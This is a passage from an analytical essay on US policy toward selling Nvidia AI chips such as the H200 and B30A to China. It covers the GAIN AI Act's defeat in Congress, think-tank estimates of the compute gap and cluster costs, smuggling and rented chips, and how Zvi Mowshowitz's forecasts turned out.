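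Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* makes a more interesting economic argument, that the right of first refusal would deter foreign buyers and lower chip prices. A Chinese company has little reason to negotiate a large order if an American rival can take the chips at the last moment, and fewer bidders would leave Nvidia with less money for research. This effect is probably small during a shortage. Nvidia was already charging less than it could, as Mowshowitz noted with some puzzlement, so losing some Chinese bids might not have lowered its prices.

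### Who backed it, and how Congress dropped it

The Semiconductor Industry Association joined Nvidia in opposing the bill. Microsoft supported it, and *The Wall Street Journal* reported in November 2025 that Amazon's cloud division had privately told Senate staff it supported the bill too. Mowshowitz treated Microsoft's support as a sign of how much was at stake, because the company was accepting political harm by giving it. But Microsoft and Amazon had as plain an interest in the outcome as Nvidia did, because they are among Nvidia's largest customers and the bill would have put them ahead of their Chinese competitors in the queue for chips.

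Outside industry, Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI regulation, and American Compass, a conservative economic think tank, wrote a joint letter supporting the bill. In *Senate Passes GAIN AI Act in the NDAA*, MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation pointed to Nvidia's work on the B30A. Tom Cotton of Arkansas and Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, co-sponsored the standalone version.

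The Senate passed its NDAA, which included the GAIN AI Act, by 77 votes to 20 on 9 October, according to Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025). The margin is poor evidence of support for the chip provision, because senators were voting on the whole defence bill. The House version had no such provision, so the two chambers had to negotiate. Huang went to Washington in early December to meet Trump and Republican senators, and told reporters that the GAIN AI Act would do America more harm than the Diffusion Rule. The compromise text, published on 7 December, left out the Act. Trump announced the H200 decision the next day.

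The supply conditions in BIS's January 2026 rule revived part of the GAIN AI Act's idea but left out the public notice. That notice would have let American buyers test an exporter's claims by asking for the chips.

Other members of Congress tried to restrict the exports directly. On 4 December 2025 Pete Ricketts, a Republican, and Chris Coons, a Democrat, introduced the SAFE Chips Act, which would have required BIS to refuse licences for the strongest chips for 30 months. The AI OVERWATCH Act would give Congress a chance to block chip exports, much as it can block arms sales. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved that bill by 42 votes to 2 in January 2026, after Sacks publicly opposed it.

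Neither bill appears to have become law by early December 2026. The standalone GAIN bill, the *Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025*, went to the Senate Banking Committee and does not seem to have passed either chamber. Any of these bills that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse when the new Congress begins, and supporters will have to reintroduce it.

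## Why did he think selling the H200 was worse?

Mowshowitz opposed the H20 sales, but he regarded that chip as "decidedly behind the frontier". The H200 worried him more because Chinese labs could train frontier models on it. He had already made most of the argument in October 2025 about another chip, the B30A.

### From the B30A to the H200

In his October post, Mowshowitz used figures from the Institute for Progress (IFP). IFP estimated that the B30A had more than 12 times the H20's processing performance, and that a cluster of B30As would cost only about 20% more than an equally powerful cluster of B300s. In IFP's most aggressive scenario, sales of the B30A turned a 31-fold American lead in new compute into a slight Chinese lead. Mowshowitz warned that China could soon reach "compute parity".

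He also argued to the White House that selling the chips would give away America's main advantage if China wanted them, and that offering them would gain nothing in the trade talks if it didn't. Trump did not offer the B30A, but he approved the H200 six weeks later. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, whom Mowshowitz quoted in December, complained that America had got nothing in exchange.

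### The compute gap

In December Mowshowitz argued that compute is America's greatest advantage in AI, that a shortage of it is what holds Chinese labs back, and that H200s would end the shortage. Most of the supporting numbers come from the think tank IFP, whose *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) projected that China would make 1–4% as many AI chips as America in 2025 and 1–2% in 2026.

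His main evidence of the shortage was DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI labs. He wrote that its paper on the V3.2 model made clear that more compute would have produced a far more capable model, and that its training runs had repeatedly run into trouble because it lacked compute and had tried to use Huawei chips. As a lab trailing its rivals, DeepSeek had an interest in blaming its hardware, but other Chinese developers made the same complaint, according to Phillips-Robins's *Don’t Panic Yet Over AI Chip Sales to China* (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Alibaba and Tencent were also reportedly pressing Beijing to let them import H200s, which suggests they didn't have enough chips.

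DeepSeek's trouble with Huawei chips is weaker evidence. According to IFP, Beijing made DeepSeek use them even though the lab owned Nvidia Hopper chips and could rent Blackwells, and DeepSeek failed to complete a training run as a result. Beijing's industrial policy caused that failure, and H200 sales would not have changed the policy.

IFP rated the H200 at almost six times the H20's power, but its advantage over Huawei's chips matters more here. By IFP's figures, the H200 has about 32% more processing power than the Ascend 910C, Huawei's best chip at the time. The 910C has about five times as much as the H20, so apart from better software, the H20 offered Chinese labs little for training that Huawei could not. The H200 was better than anything Huawei planned to make before the last quarter of 2027, and Nvidia could deliver it in far greater numbers. Mowshowitz added that China has essentially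 unlimited electricity, so with enough chips it could build more data centres than America and overtake it.

### The cost of using an older chip

ITIF's *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025) objects that selling the H200 would not give away America's main advantage, because Nvidia has moved on to Blackwell. That is true when comparing single chips, but a lab can make up for a slower chip by buying more of them, so the advantage depends on how much extra the lab has to pay.

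IFP estimated this for training from the rental prices of eight-chip servers. A B300 server performs 36 quadrillion 8-bit operations per second and an H200 server 16 quadrillion, so a Chinese lab would need 2.25 H200 servers to match each B300 server. IFP's inputs give the following result:

| Part of the cluster | Share of a B300 cluster's cost | Cost with H200s, relative to B300s | Contribution to the total |
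|---|---|---|---|
| Servers | 71% | 1.23 | 0.87 |
| Networking | 19% | 2.25 | 0.43 |
| Energy | 10% | 1.52 | 0.15 |
| Total | 100% | | 1.45 |

An H200 cluster costs about 45% more than a Blackwell one. IFP rounds this to 50%, the figure Mowshowitz repeated. Half of the extra cost is for networking, because there are more servers to connect. The estimate assumes 8-bit training. If American labs learn to train in 4-bit arithmetic, which Hopper chips like the H200 don't support, an H200 cluster would cost about five times as much as a Blackwell one. In late 2025, IFP knew of no frontier lab training in 4-bit.

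IFP's summary gives a cost premium of "1-5x" for inference, which Mowshowitz restated as 100–500% extra. IFP's fuller explanation shows that 1 means roughly equal cost, so the range is from almost no extra cost to about 400% extra. Correcting the figure helps his case, because overstating the extra cost makes the H200 look less useful to China than IFP thought it was.

But the low end of that range is debatable. Nvidia advertises a 30-fold inference advantage for Blackwell. IFP divides this by 2 because labs were not yet using 4-bit arithmetic at scale, by 3.5 for networking and by 2.5 for price, which leaves 1.7. For the networking adjustment, IFP assumes China could link H200s into much larger groups than Nvidia now supports. Industry experts told IFP that without such links, running a typical large model on H200s would cost 2.5 to 5 times as much.

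### Quantity and the 18-month delay

IFP estimated that with no exports and no smuggling, America would get 21 to 49 times as much of the compute produced in 2026 as China. Unrestricted H200 sales would cut this lead to between 1.2 and 6.7 times, depending mainly on Chinese demand and the use of 4-bit arithmetic. Mowshowitz therefore argued that if it was too late to stop the sales, Washington had to limit the number of chips sold.

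Phillips-Robins's argument was mainly about quantity. He thought a few hundred thousand H200s would leave America with a large advantage, while several million could upend the race. He cited an IFP estimate that China would buy more than 2 million in a year if it could. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that the January rule could permit up to a million. The table compares these numbers with the 600,000 chips that Reuters reported in Hong Kong and the roughly 80,000 delivered. The last column uses IFP's estimate of the Hopper and Blackwell chips installed worldwide at the end of 2025, measured in 8-bit arithmetic.

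| Number of H200s | Equivalent in H20s | Share of installed Hopper and Blackwell compute |
|---|---|---|
| 80,000 (delivered) | 0.5 million | 0.7% |
| 600,000 (held in Hong Kong) | 4.0 million | 5.5% |
| 1 million (limit under the January rule) | 6.7 million | 9% |
| 2 million (unrestricted demand) | 13.4 million | 18% |

About 220,000 H200s would match the arithmetic of every H20 that IFP thinks Nvidia had made by the end of 2025.

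Mowshowitz adopted McGuire's warning about a rolling delay. If the US makes it a rule that China can buy chips 18 months behind the frontier, each new generation will eventually go on sale there. McGuire thought Blackwell could follow by mid-2026, and Rubin later in Trump's term. He also expected American chips to keep extending their lead over Chinese ones, so an 18-month-old chip would be further ahead of China's best each year. No Chinese firm planned to match the GB200, a Blackwell product, before 2030.

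That has not happened so far. The January rule's limit excludes even the B30A, and the middle of 2026 passed without a Blackwell approval.

### Is the "tech stack" a mirage?

Mowshowitz called the "tech stack", an idea David Sacks and others used to defend chip sales, "a mirage". They argued that chips, models and cloud services work best together and that a buyer of one American part tends to adopt the rest, so Nvidia and OpenAI would compete as a team against Huawei and DeepSeek.

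He argued that developers can train a model on one company's chips and run it on another's with only a modest loss of efficiency. Anthropic, for example, uses Nvidia chips through Microsoft, Trainium chips through Amazon and TPUs through Google. His more fundamental point was that a Chinese company that buys Nvidia chips will use them for Chinese models. In the B30A post he added that foreign customers would become attached to those models, which Beijing could later move to Huawei chips.

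Anthropic's example shows that a lab can use three kinds of chip, but not that switching between them is easy. DeepSeek's failed training run is harder for Mowshowitz to explain, because a lab that good should have been able to train on Huawei's chips if chips were as interchangeable as he says. IFP describes Huawei's software as prone to malfunction and hard to fix, so a model probably moves easily only between platforms that already work well. IFP also concedes that a complete American ban could, in theory, lead expert labs like DeepSeek to do more to help Huawei improve its software, though it thinks Beijing is forcing them to help anyway.

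Chips therefore do tie developers to software, at least while the alternative is immature. But the White House's theory also requires American chips to spread American models, and Mowshowitz's criticism of that claim holds, because Chinese labs that train on Nvidia chips still produce DeepSeek and Qwen.

### The argument with Huang

In April 2026, Huang defended the sales at length in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Mowshowitz replied in a long post and disclosed there that he owns Nvidia shares. If the sales were good for Nvidia, he was arguing against his own financial interest.

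Patel asked Huang whether it would be dangerous for Chinese companies to train a model like Anthropic's Mythos, which can find and exploit unknown flaws in software. Huang answered that Mythos had needed only a "fairly mundane amount" of compute, which China already had. Mowshowitz considered this plainly false. He wrote that China had about as much compute as America before the controls and now had about a tenth as much.

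Huang also said that Chinese firms want Nvidia's chips because they are better. Transformer's *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang* makes the same criticism as Mowshowitz: if Huawei's chips are good enough, Nvidia has little market to lose, and if they are not, selling Nvidia's chips to China will speed up Chinese AI.

Huang could partly resolve this contradiction. China may have enough compute to train one dangerous model if it pools its chips, but too little to run that model at scale. Export controls would then not stop China from training the model, but they would still limit its use. Peter Wildeford, a forecaster Mowshowitz quoted, thought the difference between a thousand and a million hacking agents was huge.

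Huang proposed an agreement with China not to use AI for such purposes. Mowshowitz supports talks, but he asked how anyone would verify the agreement, especially when Chinese labs release their models for anyone to download, including North Korea. As a compromise, he suggested that Nvidia meet Western demand before discussing whether to sell the remaining chips to China. He said Huang opposed this kind of compromise too, as the campaign against the GAIN AI Act had shown.

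### War, racing and public opinion

One reader of the December post argued that trade gives both countries a reason to avoid war, and that China is less likely to endanger TSMC's factories in Taiwan while it benefits from them. The reader compared export controls to the American embargo on Japan before Pearl Harbor. Mowshowitz doesn't discuss the risk of war in the post. In April he conceded that some arguments against the controls might have merit, but he called them "galaxy brain takes", meaning too clever to trust.

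The objection deserves a fuller answer, because a war over Taiwan would be far worse than losing part of a lead in compute. But H200 sales seem a weak way to prevent one. Beijing turned away most of the chips to reduce its dependence on foreign suppliers, and Chinese companies were already benefiting from TSMC's work by renting chips abroad.

Other readers objected to the race itself. A European on the forum LessWrong, worried about artificial superintelligence (ASI, or AI far more capable than any human), doubted that China would be more reckless than America and called the rivalry the real danger. Mowshowitz had deliberately argued on the White House's terms. He himself feared that if China caught up, whoever built ASI would do so "in extreme haste and recklessness", and that America would be in a worse position to negotiate a deal. In April he said he was not telling America to race. In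 November, *Jensen Huang Really Liked Selling China Advanced AI Chips* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argued that China's access to Nvidia chips had forced American labs to go faster.

He and his critics both want less haste, but they disagree about whether a large American lead would bring it. A lead gives American labs time to be careful, but they may not use it, because they also compete with one another. Arguing in terms of beating China also risks making any slowdown look like defeat, even when the writer would welcome one.

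The title of the December post also calls the sale unpopular. Mowshowitz quoted many analysts and journalists who condemned it, and concluded, "Nobody wants this. Well, almost no one." That fairly describes most chip-policy specialists, although Ben Thompson's newsletter, Stratechery, called the approval "A Good Decision". Congress was hostile too, as the House committee vote on the AI OVERWATCH Act showed the next month. *Congress Roasts Jensen Huang* (2026), Mowshowitz's account of the December Senate hearing, describes anger in both parties. He also claimed that the public disliked the sale, which would take a poll to establish.

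### Smuggled and rented chips

Chinese companies had other ways to get Nvidia's chips. In *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, Grunewald (2026) estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips probably make up almost half of China's AI compute. Huang had insisted for years that there was no evidence of smuggling.

*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an article from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that restricted Nvidia chips totaling more than 1.5 gigawatts ended up in China. By IFP's power figures, servers holding 80,000 H200s draw about 0.1 gigawatts, roughly a fifteenth as much.

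Chinese companies could, for the most part, legally rent Nvidia chips in foreign data centres until November 2026. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that data centres in Malaysia had become a key source of Nvidia compute for leading Chinese AI companies (cited in Parekh, 2026, in *AI*). Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on banned Blackwell chips, possibly in data centres abroad. It also cites a forecast by the investment bank Jefferies that the new rule on foreign data centres could cost Nvidia $44–62 billion in revenue next year. By comparison, Nvidia's best quarter of licensed Hopper sales to China brought in $2.4 billion.

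Direct sales therefore mattered less than the December post suggests. A lab that can rent Blackwells in Malaysia gains less from H200s at home, and Phillips-Robins expected that many of the first few hundred thousand H200s would only replace chips that Chinese developers would otherwise have smuggled or rented. IFP's estimate of a 21- to 49-fold American lead assumed no smuggling, so it overstates the lead America had to lose.

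But Washington can cut off rented chips, as it began to do in November, while a chip in a Chinese data centre stays there. The new rule therefore makes direct sales more important. Milton Mueller, who directs the Internet Governance Project, sees such extensions of the controls as a sign that the policy is failing. In *Jensen Huang saga hides America's big chip blunder*, he argues that controls on compute cannot work without spreading to more and more of the digital economy, and that they push Chinese firms towards local suppliers.

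### How his forecasts turned out

In October 2025 Mowshowitz thought it "highly unlikely" that China would turn down the B30A, partly because Nvidia's shares had risen 9% on the prospect of a sale. He was probably too confident. Beijing never had to decide about that chip, but it turned away most of the H200s, which were also better than anything Huawei made.

By December he was more careful. He wrote that if China somehow refused the H200s, the approval would do "little harm but also little good". CSIS reports that in January 2026 Chinese customs officials told agents that H200s were "not permitted" to enter the country, and few arrived before August. He was right that a refusal would limit the harm from added compute. Phillips-Robins had pointed to a different harm, which did not depend on deliveries. Washington had spent years asking Japan, the Netherlands and Taiwan to give up sales to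 China for common security, and its own approval gave them a reason to stop doing so.

Nvidia's shares rose only about 1.3% on the H200 announcement and soon lost half of that. Mowshowitz took this as a hint that sales might stay limited, and they did. But he had listed eight possible explanations for the small rise, so the outcome is weak evidence of whether he read the market correctly.

CNBC expected H200 sales to China of $3.5 billion a quarter, which he said would be "a disaster for national security". Nvidia sold $2.4 billion, about two-thirds of that, in the quarter that ended in October 2026, but that was the only quarter of substantial sales before the halt. At $30,000 per chip, CNBC's rate would have sent China about 470,000 H200s in a year, nearly six times the estimated 80,000 sold.

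After Huang's return, Mowshowitz predicted in *Jensen Huang Reinstated As Nvidia CEO at Behest of President Trump* (2026) that Nvidia would probably go back to selling China as many chips as it could. Nanos and colleagues think the new rules and the mood in Congress prevent a return to the old arrangement. Both could be right if Nvidia wants to sell China more chips but can't.
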